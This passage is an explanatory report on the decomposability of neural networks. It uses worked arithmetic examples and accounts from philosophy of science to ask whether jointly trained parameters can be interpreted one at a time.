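# Decomposability of neural networks: whether jointly trained parameters can be understood one at a time

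## Networks, training and the question of parts

A model is decomposable when each of its parts has a meaning, people can study each part separately, and the separate findings add up to an explanation of the whole. A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers, is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure sets these numbers automatically, adjusting all of them together to reduce a single measure of error over many examples. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude from this that no parameter means anything alone, but other researchers are still trying to explain trained networks part by part.

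Most of that work goes on in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the practical reasons for studying this. Developers could monitor an AI system for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit its parameters to change its behaviour, or predict what it will do in untested situations. All of this would be easier if the network could be divided into parts that can be understood one at a time.

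### A network with six parameters

A network small enough to work out on paper shows what the basic words refer to. Suppose it has to predict a pupil's mark in a quiz from two numbers, hours of revision (x₁) and hours of tutoring (x₂). Between the two inputs and the one output sit two hidden units, A and B. A unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of the numbers coming into it and then applies a simple function to the sum. The function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols:

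- A = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)
- B = max(0, w₃x₁ + w₄x₂)
- prediction = w₅A + w₆B

The six w's are the parameters. Most real networks also add a constant, the bias, to each sum. Biases are parameters too, but this example leaves them out. Units that take the same inputs form a layer, so A and B make up this network's one hidden layer. Deeper networks stack many layers, and each computes its values from those of the layer before. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where a⁽⁰⁾ is the input and a⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of values at layer l. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to decompose what they call a small language model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters.

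Let the weights be w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5, w₃ = −1, w₄ = 3, w₅ = 2 and w₆ = −1. Mira revised for two hours and had one hour of tutoring. For her, A is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, B is −1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 1, and the prediction is 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. Tom revised for one hour and had no tutoring. For him, A is 1, the sum in B is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the prediction is 2. Running an input through the network is called a forward pass, and the resulting values of A and B are called activations. Activations differ from pupil to pupil, but the parameters are the same for every pupil and don't change after training.

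Unit B is inactive for Tom, so it contributes nothing to the units it feeds into. Researchers test whether a part has an effect by ablation, which means removing or neutralising the part and seeing what changes. Setting B to zero changes Mira's prediction from 4 to 5 and leaves Tom's unchanged. A gentler ablation would replace B with its average over the two pupils, 0.5, and Mira's prediction would then be 4.5. The result of an ablation therefore depends on both the input and what the experimenter puts in the part's place. Joshi and colleagues class ablations as interventions, in the sense used in causal inference: they can show that changing a part changes the output under the conditions tested, which is weaker than showing that the part is the mechanism behind a behaviour.

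### One step of training

Mira and Tom both scored 3, so the network was wrong about each by one mark. The loss measures how wrong the network is. A common choice is the squared error, which gives (4 − 3)² = 1 for Mira and (2 − 3)² = 1 for Tom. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training examples small.

Training adjusts the parameters using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases and the others stay fixed. In Mira's example, the loss rises with the prediction at a rate of 2 × (4 − 3) = 2. The prediction contains w₅ multiplied by A, so the gradient for w₅ is 2 × 2.5 = 5. The calculation for w₁ goes back one more layer. Since w₁ multiplies x₁ inside A, and w₅ then multiplies A, the gradient for w₁ is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Working backwards from the loss through the layers in this way is called backpropagation. An update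 then subtracts from each parameter its gradient multiplied by a small number called the learning rate, here 0.01.

| Parameter | Before | Gradient (Mira) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 8 | 0.92 |
| w₂ | 0.5 | 4 | 0.46 |
| w₃ | −1 | −4 | −0.96 |
| w₄ | 3 | −2 | 3.02 |
| w₅ | 2 | 5 | 1.95 |
| w₆ | −1 | 2 | −1.02 |

With the new weights, the prediction for Mira is about 3.36, and her loss drops from 1 to 0.13. The update did not use Tom's example, but it lowers his prediction from 2 to 1.79 and raises his loss to 1.45. The average loss over the two pupils still falls, from 1 to about 0.79.

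The update could have used both pupils at once. In full-batch training, every update averages the gradients of all the training examples. The procedure can also update after each example, as in the table. Mini-batch training, the usual practice for large networks, lies between these. The procedure draws a group of examples, called a batch, averages their gradients and makes one update for each batch. An epoch is one complete pass through the training set. With a thousand examples, an epoch contains one update in full-batch training, ten with batches of a hundred, and a thousand when the procedure uses one example at a time.

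These choices affect where the parameters end up. Mira's gradient for w₅ is 5 and Tom's is −2, so her example pushes w₅ down and his pushes it up. Averaged in one batch, the gradients give 1.5, and a single update moves w₅ from 2 to 1.985. If the examples are used one at a time, w₅ ends at about 1.972 with Mira first and about 1.957 with Tom first. The order matters because the second update starts from weights that the first has changed. The differences are tiny here, but they can add up over the many updates of a real training run.

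Progress on a batch can also be misleading, as Tom's case suggests, because loss may fall on the examples in the batch and rise on others. Uber's *Introducing LCA* presents a way of dividing the progress of training among individual parameters. Batches drive the updates, but the method measures learning by the loss on the entire training set.

### Features and directions

Somebody chose meanings for the quiz network's inputs but not for its hidden units, A and B. If hidden units represent anything, it is something that training happened to produce. Interpretability researchers use the term "features" for the things hidden units might represent.

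In statistics, a feature is often just an input variable, such as hours of revision. In interpretability, it usually means a property of the input that the network's activations represent, such as whether a sentence is in French. This report uses the second sense from here on. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no satisfying formal definition. Joshi and colleagues define a feature geometrically, as a subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart) of the space of the network's internal values. They treat whether a feature means anything to a person as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

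The small network's hidden layer has two activations, so each pupil is a point on a plane, with Mira at (2.5, 1) and Tom at (1, 0). This plane is the layer's activation space. A direction in it is an arrow from the origin, and every point lies some distance along the arrow. Along the arrow (0.6, 0.8), Mira's distance is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.3 and Tom's is 0.6. If this distance rose and fell with how well prepared pupils were, across many pupils, researchers would say that the direction represents preparedness, although neither A nor B does so alone. A single neuron is a special case of a direction, since the distance along the arrow (1, 0) is A's activation.

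Researchers turned to directions partly because individual neurons proved hard to interpret. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) reproduce the example of a unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Directions often seem easier to interpret. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) recalls a well-known 2013 finding that subtracting the vector for "man" from a language model's vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The linear representation hypothesis generalises from cases like this. It holds that networks represent concepts as directions, that several concepts together correspond to the sum of their vectors, and that a longer vector means more of the concept. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the strong form of the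 hypothesis, that every concept works this way, is false for some models, while the claim that some concepts do has better support. A layer may also hold more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

All of this concerns activations. The weights turn one layer's activations into the next layer's, and a catalogue of directions does not yet explain how they do it. Sharkey and colleagues consider it a general weakness of the field that researchers have studied activations much more than weights.

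### The engine and the network

A mechanic can take the fuel pump out of a car, run it on a bench and say what it does. The pump moves petrol from the tank to the engine, whatever gearbox the car has. Enough descriptions like this, along with an account of how the parts connect, explain the car. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering "an engine, a piece of software, or a neural network" in the same way, as breaking it into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those hypotheses. If the tests fail, either the hypotheses or the division into parts needs more work.

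Engines are easier to understand part by part because people designed them in parts. The developers of a network design its training process, and the mechanisms inside the network emerge from training. The network does have visible pieces, its neurons and layers, but Bushnaq and colleagues point out that these do not always match individual computations that a person could interpret. The parameters form a single vector, a long list of numbers with no obvious way to divide it.

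Some fitted models do come in readable pieces. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a researcher, Laura, who uses data from Portuguese schools to predict pupils' marks in mathematics from their marks in Portuguese, both on a scale from 0 to 20. Her first model is a straight line:

predicted maths mark = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese mark − 12.55)

Both fitted numbers are easy to interpret. The model predicts a maths mark of 10.46 for a pupil with the average Portuguese mark of 12.55, and adds 0.77 for each further point in Portuguese. This comes close to what Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation.

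Laura then fits a three-layer neural network to all her data on the pupils. It predicts much better than the line, with a mean squared error on unseen pupils of 8.9 rather than 16.0. But she can no longer say what any of the fitted numbers means. A large weight in the first layer might raise the predicted mark, lower it or make no difference, depending on the rest of the model.

The argument that such a network cannot have an explanation by parameters has three steps:

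1. Explaining something by its parts requires parts that people can understand separately.
2. Joint training makes every parameter depend on the other parameters and on all the training data.
3. So nobody can explain the parameters of a trained network one at a time.

Researchers who try to decompose networks also accept step 1. Sharkey and colleagues want to study the parts of a network "in isolation", and Bushnaq and colleagues ask for the slightly weaker "relative isolation".

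The quiz network illustrates step 2. One update on Mira's example changed all six weights, and the size of the change in w₁ depended on w₅, which was 2 at the time. A further update on Tom's example would have changed w₁ again. After many epochs, the value of w₁ reflects many such updates, each of which depended on the other weights at the time and the examples in the batch. Laura's first-layer weight shows another kind of dependence, since its effect on a prediction varies with the rest of the finished network.

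Some papers defend step 3 in strong terms. Freiesleben and colleagues call the analysis of single model elements "a hopeless enterprise" for current networks, whose training does not force each element to represent something. They are interested in what a model can teach scientists about the world, and they recommend analyzing the model as a whole. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, in Communications of the ACM, claims that a hidden unit cannot represent anything meaningful on its own, and that only a collection of units together represents something like a cat's whiskers. The article goes further than step 3, arguing that the individual contributions are lost once the network has combined its units, and that explaining a neural network is therefore impossible.

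## What it means for a model to be decomposable

The argument against explaining a network by its parameters depends on what it takes to understand a part separately. The part might need to have a meaning of its own, to do the same thing whatever surrounds it, or to have a value that comes from a few identifiable training examples. Machine learning researchers and philosophers of science have both written about decomposability, but not always with the same property in mind.

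### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton describes three ways a model can be transparent, meaning that a person has some grasp of how it works. One is decomposability, or transparency of the components, which requires every part to have an intuitive explanation. His first example is a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of tests. One node in a medical tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. In a linear model, such as Laura's line for maths marks, a parameter could stand for the strength of the association between one input and the outcome.

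Simulatability is transparency of the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The quiz network is simulatable, since its predictions for Mira and Tom took a few lines of arithmetic. It still isn't decomposable in Lipton's sense, because nobody has an intuitive explanation of unit A or of the weight w₁. A large decision tree can have the opposite problem if every test is in plain language but there are thousands of them, too many for anyone to hold in mind. Lipton notes that a tree's size can grow much faster than the work of making one prediction. For example, a balanced tree with 1,023 nodes reaches any prediction in nine tests.

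Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, training provably reaches a unique solution, even on data that nobody has collected yet. Lipton wrote in 2016 that the training procedures for deep networks worked well, but that nobody understood how they worked or could guarantee that they would work on a new problem. He added that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

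Lipton's definition of decomposability covers the inputs as well as the parameters. A linear model is not decomposable if its inputs are anonymous or built from complicated combinations of measurements. Linear models often need such heavily engineered inputs to match the performance of deep networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. Lipton cites a case from his own research in which linear models could approach a neural network's accuracy only by giving up decomposability. He therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks.

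"Intuitive explanation" is a loose standard. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out that describing a component as "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial. They want an explanation detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the component computes, to within a chosen tolerance. They also want the explanations of the parts to combine into an explanation of the whole, which Lipton's definition does not mention. Without that second requirement, a researcher who divided the model badly could describe every part correctly and still learn nothing about how the model behaves as a whole.

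### Weak and strong interactions

Scientists who study other complex systems have long faced the same problem of choosing parts. In the early 1960s, the economist Herbert Simon described what he called nearly decomposable systems, in which the interactions inside each part are strong and those between parts are weak but not negligible. By contrast, physicists can treat a very thin gas as fully decomposable into molecules, because the molecules hardly affect one another.

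Simon's example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between the rooms are good insulators, and each room contains cubicles with thin partitions between them. Suppose there are two rooms, each with two cubicles of equal size. The cubicles in one room start at 30°C and 20°C, and those in the other at 18°C and 12°C. After a few hours, the first room is close to 25°C throughout and the second close to 15°C. After a few days, the whole building is close to 20°C. Over the first few hours, anyone could predict a room's temperatures by looking at that room alone. Over several days the other room matters too, but only through its average temperature.

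The mathematical version uses a matrix whose entry rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. If the matrix lists the cubicles room by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal. The system is nearly decomposable if every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Near decomposability is therefore a matter of degree, since it depends on how small ε has to be. Simon accepted that very few conceivable systems would qualify, but he thought that many natural ones did. He also allowed for exceptions, such as consumption in an economy, which needs separate treatment because consumers buy from nearly all industries, while most industries deal mainly with a few others.

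He illustrated why separate parts are useful with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who had to find the whole combination at once would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicked at its correct setting, the burglar could set the dials one at a time, in about five hundred attempts. Researchers who test hypotheses about one part of a network at a time hope that they can similarly check each part without first understanding the others.

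### When a whole is only the sum of its parts

Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, approaches the matter from the other side, by asking when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. A property of the whole is then a mere aggregate of the properties of the parts. In a later article, Wimsatt sets out four conditions for this:

- Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
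- Adding or removing parts changes the amount of the property but not its kind.
- Taking the system apart and regrouping the pieces leaves the property unchanged.
- The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing it.

He illustrates the conditions with amplifiers connected in a row. If three idealised amplifiers multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5, the row multiplies it by 30, whatever their order and however an engineer groups them. Adding a fourth would change only the total multiplier. Real amplifiers have limits, so their order can matter. Suppose one amplifier doubles a signal but cannot put out more than 10 volts, and another multiplies by five and can put out up to 100. A 4-volt signal comes out at 40 volts if it goes through the doubling amplifier first, but at 10 volts if it goes through the other one first.

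Mass is one of the very few properties that meet all four conditions under every way of dividing the system. Volume doesn't meet them, since salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and water did separately. Wimsatt warns that scientists often make a property look like an aggregate by idealising the system, as with the amplifiers, and then forget that they idealised it.

Whether a model is decomposable also depends on which parts we divide it into. Biologists can often estimate how common a type of sperm or egg cell will be by multiplying the frequencies of the chromosomes in it. Multiplying the frequencies of the individual genes usually gives the wrong answer, because genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together. Similarly, a network might not decompose well into neurons or single weights but still decompose well into other parts.

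A system can fail Wimsatt's conditions and still be explainable in terms of its parts. An electronic oscillator consists of a resistor, a capacitor and an inductor in a closed circuit with a voltage source. None of these parts oscillates alone, so the circuit is more than an aggregate, but engineers can still derive its frequency from the properties of the parts and how they are connected.

Wimsatt takes from the biologist Richard Levins a distinction between aggregates, composed systems and evolved systems. The oscillator is a composed system, since engineers can specify each part completely by studying it in isolation. In an evolved system the parts developed together, and it may not be obvious what the parts are. A trained network seems closer to an evolved system than to a composed one, because training changed all its weights together. Wimsatt suggests that analyzing an evolved system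 may require several complementary decompositions rather than one.

### From single locations to integrated systems

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson studied how biologists and neuroscientists look for the parts of a system. In their account, decomposition distinguishes a system's components and what they do, while localisation assigns particular functions to particular structures. They regard both strategies as useful, but say both can fail because they assume that nature is largely decomposable, which is not always true.

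*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) describes how explanations of this kind typically become more complicated. Scientists often begin by assigning a whole activity to one component, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he attributed articulate speech to an area at the front of the brain. Later work divides the activity among several components. In 1874, for example, Carl Wernicke assigned different language tasks to different areas. Researchers then often find feedback between the components and end up explaining an integrated system. A system could be more interconnected still, to the point that no component had a task of its own.

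The components of an integrated system have what Bechtel calls "first-order independence". Scientists can say what each component does, although the others influence how it does it. His main example is a model of the macaque visual system, with 32 brain regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all those possible. Different regions still seem to process colour, shape and movement.

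A steam engine's centrifugal governor is a smaller example of the same thing. When the flywheel speeds up, two hinged arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the flywheel. Every part continuously affects the others, and some cognitive scientists used the governor as a model of a system that people should not divide into components with separate jobs. Bechtel replies that the parts do have separate jobs, since the arms convert speed into a position and the valve controls the flow of steam. He grants that nobody would identify these jobs by thinking abstractly about the steps needed to regulate speed, without looking at what the parts do.

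*Getting over Atomism* uses "holist" for the inference that a system's behaviour is not decomposable because its parts interact and are sensitive to context. The argument that parameters cannot be explained one at a time because they were trained jointly closely resembles this inference. The governor is a counterexample to the holist inference, but it shows only that the inference can fail. In biochemistry, researchers often study isolated parts of a metabolic pathway and assume that the results will explain the whole pathway. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on this practice, takes seriously the challenge that pathways may lack the modular structure the practice requires.

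### Three questions to ask of a part

These accounts, together with the worry about joint training, suggest three questions:

- **Meaning:** can people state what the part means without describing the rest of the model? If they can do so for every part, the model has semantic decomposability. This is close to Lipton's definition, and to what Freiesleben and colleagues call elementwise representation.
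- **Function:** does the part make much the same contribution whatever anyone does to the other parts? If every part does, the model has functional decomposability. Simon and Wimsatt were mainly concerned with this.
- **Data:** can researchers trace the part's value to particular training examples? This is data attribution. Simon's building and the steam governor did not learn from examples, so the question did not arise for them.

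A yes to one question doesn't guarantee a yes to the others. A room in Simon's building is largely independent of the other rooms over a few hours, but it doesn't represent anything. A region of the visual system may have a task we can describe even though signals from other regions alter its activity.

The same thing happens in models much simpler than a neural network. Gauderis and colleagues give decision trees and linear models as standard examples of models whose structure allows a direct and complete interpretation. If joint training or interaction between parts causes trouble even in these models, the trouble is not unique to neural networks.

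### A small decision tree

A tree for predicting quiz marks might begin by testing whether a pupil revised for more than two hours. If not, it predicts a mark of 2. For the remaining pupils, a second test checks whether they had any tutoring, and the tree predicts 7 if they did and 4 if they didn't. The training data consist of eight pupils:

| Group | Marks in the training data | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
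| Two hours of revision or less | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 |
| More than two hours, no tutoring | 3, 5 | 4 |
| More than two hours, some tutoring | 6, 8 | 7 |

Every number in this tree has a plain meaning. The 7, for example, is the average mark of pupils who revised for more than two hours and had tutoring. Explaining it requires describing both tests on the path to that prediction, but not the tree's other predictions.

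The parts are less independent in their effects. Changing the predicted mark of 4 to a 5 would not affect any pupil in the other two groups. But raising the first threshold from two hours to three would affect a tutored pupil who revised for two and a half hours. Her predicted mark would fall from 7 to 2 because she would no longer reach the test for tutoring, even though that test had not changed.

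The parts of the tree also differ in how much of the data they depend on. The 7 is the average of two marks, 6 and 8. Without the pupil who scored 8, it would be 6, and the other predictions would stay the same as long as the tests did. The tests depend on more of the data, because the training procedure chooses the first one by comparing how well different tests would divide all eight pupils. Changing a few marks could lead it to choose a different first test, and it would then refit everything below.

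### Naive Bayes

Some spam filters classify emails using a method called naive Bayes. Suppose the training data contain 40 spam emails and 60 legitimate ones. The word "prize" appears in 20 of the spam emails (0.5) and 3 of the legitimate ones (0.05), so it is ten times as common in spam. The word "winner" appears in 16 spam emails (0.4) and 6 legitimate ones (0.1), so it is four times as common in spam.

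Before anyone looks at the words, the odds that an email is spam are 40 to 60, or 2/3. Naive Bayes multiplies these odds by the ratio for each word. For an email that contains both words, this gives

odds of spam = 2/3 × 10 × 4 ≈ 26.7,

which corresponds to a probability of about 96%.

Here the answer to all three questions is yes. The parameter 0.5 is the proportion of spam emails that contain "prize", and understanding it requires no knowledge of "winner". The word "prize" multiplies the odds by 10 whether or not "winner" is in the model, much as each of Wimsatt's ideal amplifiers multiplies the signal by the same amount in any position. The data behind the parameter are also easy to find, because training consists of counting and anyone can list the 20 spam emails that contain the word. Removing one of them would change the proportion to 19/39, or about 0.49, and would not affect the two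 proportions for legitimate emails.

The method gets this result by treating the words as independent within each class, which is why it is called "naive". Suppose that all 16 spam emails with "winner" also contained "prize", and that only three legitimate emails contained both. Among training emails with both words, the odds of spam would be 16 to 3, or about 5.3, but the model would still give 26.7 because it would count much of the same evidence twice. So a model can be wrong because it is fully decomposable, if the things it describes depend on each other in ways it ignores.

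Logistic regression also combines words by multiplying odds, but it fits all the weights together, so it can correct for the overlap between words. The weight for "prize" then depends on whether "winner" is in the model. The same dependence is easier to follow in ordinary linear regression.

### A coefficient that changes sign

Lipton warns against "blindly" accepting that linear models are decomposable. In his example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. He does not work through the example, but a few invented numbers can illustrate how the sign can change.

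Let a be 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 for anyone else, let b be a score for frailty, and let y be a score for flu risk. Suppose that y = 3b − a for everybody. Frail people are more likely to get vaccinated, so the average frailty score is 0.8 higher among the vaccinated. Four people are enough for the example:

| Person | Vaccinated (a) | Frailty (b) | Flu risk (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
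| 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 7.4 |

A regression on both inputs recovers the equation exactly, with a coefficient of −1 for vaccination. Now suppose that the researcher leaves frailty out. The average risk is 3 for the two unvaccinated people and 4.4 for the two vaccinated people, so the coefficient becomes +1.4. The algebra gives the same answer. Average frailty is 1 + 0.8a, and substituting this for b gives

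y = 3(1 + 0.8a) − a = 3 + 1.4a.

The coefficient without frailty is the original −1 plus 3 × 0.8, the part of frailty's effect that vaccination now stands in for.

Both coefficients are correct. Among equally frail people, the vaccinated have a risk score one point lower than the unvaccinated, but among people in general their score is 1.4 points higher. A reader can't tell which of these comparisons a coefficient describes without knowing what else is in the model, so its meaning depends on the rest of the model to a limited extent. To interpret the −1, a reader has to know that the model includes frailty, but not that frailty's coefficient is 3.

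A coefficient can depend on the other inputs during fitting and still work independently of them afterwards. If someone reduced the coefficient of frailty from 3 to 2 in the finished equation, or deleted the frailty term altogether, vaccination would still subtract exactly one point. Its contribution becomes +1.4 only if the researcher removes frailty and fits the model again. Any experiment that removes part of a model therefore has to specify whether the remaining parts are refitted.

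The regression's debt to its data is exact, but it is also shared. With the usual method of fitting, which minimises the squared error, each coefficient is a weighted sum of the outcomes. For the model with frailty, the coefficient of vaccination is

−0.3 × 0 − 0.7 × 6 + 0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 7.4 = −1.

Leaving frailty out of the model changes the weights to −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the sum to +1.4. Person 3 then has the same influence on the coefficient as person 4, but has more when frailty is included. The weights also depend on the vaccination and frailty of all four people. Researchers can work out each person's contribution, but they can't attribute the coefficient to just one person or a few.

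The parameters of a linear regression thus depend on one another and on all the training data, just as a neural network's do in step 2 of the argument. People can still state what the regression parameters mean, provided they also name the other inputs, so joint fitting alone can't make a network's weights meaningless. The position of the weights in the model may matter more. A regression coefficient multiplies an input that already has a name, and the result is added directly to the prediction. In the quiz network, w₁ feeds into unit A, which has no name, and w₁'s effect on the prediction depends on w₅.

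## How joint training makes each weight depend on the others

The coefficients of a linear regression depend on one another during fitting, but the finished formula is still easy to read. A model with two weights and two training examples is enough to show where this dependence comes from. Placing the weights in successive layers adds another kind of dependence, which remains after training.

### Two examples and two weights

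Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at zero, and training continues until the squared error can't fall any further. Example P has the inputs (1, 0) and the target 1. Example Q has the inputs (0.6, 0.8) and the target 0.

Training on P alone moves the weights to (1, 0). P's second input is zero, so w₂ gets no gradient and stays at 0. Training on Q alone leaves the weights at (0, 0), because the model already predicts Q's target of 0. When the model trains on both examples, fitting P requires w₁ = 1, and fitting Q then requires 0.6 × 1 + 0.8w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −0.75.

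| Training data | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| P alone | 1 | 0 |
| Q alone, target 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P and Q, target of Q 0 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Q alone, target 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| P and Q, target of Q 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Neither example alone would produce w₂ = −0.75. Fitting P raises the prediction for Q to 0.6, and w₂ has to bring it back down to 0. If Q's target were 1 instead, 0.6 would be too low, and w₂ would be 0.5. The separate solutions would then add up to (1.6, 0.8), which gives wrong predictions for both examples.

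The weight w₂ is still as easy to interpret as any regression coefficient, but its value cannot be explained by adding what P and Q would each have produced alone.

### How overlap spreads through the data

P affects the prediction for Q because their inputs overlap. To measure the overlap, multiply the matching entries of the two inputs and add the results. For P and Q this gives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The general formula for the weights uses the overlaps between all pairs of examples:

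w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Here X is a matrix with one row of inputs per example, Xᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, and y is the list of targets. The matrix XXᵀ contains the overlaps, including each input's overlap with itself. For P and Q, the matrix and its inverse are

XXᵀ = [1, 0.6; 0.6, 1] and (XXᵀ)⁻¹ = [1.5625, −0.9375; −0.9375, 1.5625],

with a semicolon between the rows. Multiplying the inverse by the targets (1, 0) gives one coefficient per example, 1.5625 for P and −0.9375 for Q. The weights are then the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient:

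1.5625 × (1, 0) − 0.9375 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, −0.75).

Q's coefficient is not zero, even though Q's target is zero and Q alone would leave the weights unchanged. The coefficient comes entirely from P's target and the overlap between P and Q.

The formula works only if there are at least as many weights as examples and no example's inputs are a weighted sum of the other examples' inputs. If there are more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that training converges to the perfect fit closest to its starting point. If training starts with all weights at zero, the formula gives this fit, which has the smallest weights overall.

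Examples can affect each other without overlapping directly. Suppose a model with three weights is trained on P, Q and a third example, R, and all three inputs have length 1. Q overlaps with both P and R by 0.6, but P and R don't overlap. Raising R's target by 1 then raises P's coefficient by about 1.29, because it changes the coefficient Q needs, which changes the one P needs. In a large dataset, chains like this can connect almost every example to every other.

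When two inputs have zero overlap, they are orthogonal (at right angles), and the coupling between the examples disappears. Suppose the inputs are (0.6, 0.8) with target 1 and (0.8, −0.6) with target 2. The first example alone gives the weights (0.6, 0.8), and the second alone gives (1.6, −1.2). Together they give (2.2, −0.4), which is the sum of the two. Both weights still depend on both examples, but each example's contribution does not depend on the other example.

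Most regressions have far more examples than weights, so no setting of the weights fits every example exactly. The overlaps that matter for interpreting the coefficients are then between columns of the data, such as vaccination and frailty in the flu example. *Regression 2* (Tibshirani, 2013) finds the coefficient of one input by predicting that input from all the others, then regressing the outcome on the part they fail to predict. This procedure produced the weights on the four people's risk scores in the flu example.

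If the columns are orthogonal, nothing needs removing, and the inputs "have no effect on each other's parameter estimates" (*Multiple Regression From Simple Univariate Regression*). For example, when Laura fitted her line for maths marks, she subtracted the average Portuguese mark, 12.55, from each pupil's Portuguese mark, which made that column orthogonal to the constant term. The constant, 10.46, is therefore the average maths mark, and it would be the same if the slope were different.

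### Learning one example after another

So far the model has learned P and Q together. Suppose instead that it trains on P until the error is zero and then trains on Q without seeing P again. After P the weights are (1, 0), and the prediction for Q is 0.6. Correcting this error moves the weights along Q's inputs:

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48).

The prediction for Q is now 0, as it should be, but the prediction for P has fallen from the correct value of 1 to 0.64. The weights (1, −0.75) would have fitted both examples perfectly, but training on Q alone did not reach them because it did not take the error on P into account.

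*Perspectives in Memory Research* lists interference between stored items, especially related ones, among the severe limitations of linear models that store associations in a matrix. Neural networks with hidden layers turned out to have the same problem, sometimes in an extreme form called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting.

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews the early experiments. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 sums that add one to a number from 1 to 9, in either order. Once it had learned them all, they trained it on the 17 corresponding sums for two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list also forget the first, but gradually.

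McCloskey and Cohen blamed the "single set of shared weights", as did Ratcliff, who found similar results. This sharing also lets a network generalise, since what it learns from one example can improve its predictions for others. But a low score can exaggerate how much the network has lost. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks could often relearn the old material very quickly, which suggests that the weights still held much of it. According to French, later work found that this wasn't true in every case.

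French attributes forgetting largely to overlap between the activations that different examples produce in the hidden layers. Many early remedies were meant to reduce this overlap, for example by recoding the inputs to be more nearly orthogonal or by letting only a few hidden units respond strongly to each example. Forgetting decreased, but networks with such sparse activations generalised less well and were worse at telling inputs apart. These are serious drawbacks to keeping examples apart as a way of making networks easier to understand.

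Evron and colleagues found that intermediate overlap causes the most forgetting after one pass. They analysed linear models that learn two tasks in sequence, each consisting of one or more examples, and proved that the model never forgets the first task, whatever the targets, only if every angle between the two sets of inputs is 0 or 90 degrees. The angle between P and Q is about 53 degrees. The result assumes that weights of limited size can fit both tasks. Without this assumption, two nearly identical inputs with different targets could make the model forget almost everything about the first task.

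Training on the earlier examples again reverses the forgetting. If training alternates between P and Q, fitting each one completely before switching, the prediction for P after each round is 0.64, then 0.87, then 0.95. The remaining error is multiplied by 0.36, the square of the overlap, each round, and the weights approach (1, −0.75). If the inputs overlapped by 0.99, the error would be multiplied by 0.98 instead, and the weights would take far longer to settle. A model that sees a long sequence of tasks only once can forget nearly all of the earlier ones, but Evron and colleagues proved that forgetting tends to zero if the tasks keep repeating in a fixed cycle or in random order.

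This is why developers usually mix different kinds of examples throughout training instead of training on one subject at a time. French describes a similar contrast in rats. Rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8, took as long to switch back to 40 as they had to switch to 8. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly.

Mixing prevents forgetting by making the weights a compromise among all the examples. The −0.48 that the model reached after training on P and then Q is no easier to attribute than −0.75, and it predicts P badly. Training on the examples one after another therefore doesn't give each of them its own weights. That would require the examples to use different weights or have orthogonal inputs.

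### Weights in successive layers

The weights in the two-example model sit side by side, and the prediction adds their contributions. Consider a chain instead, with one input, one hidden unit and no ReLU:

prediction = w₂ × w₁ × x.

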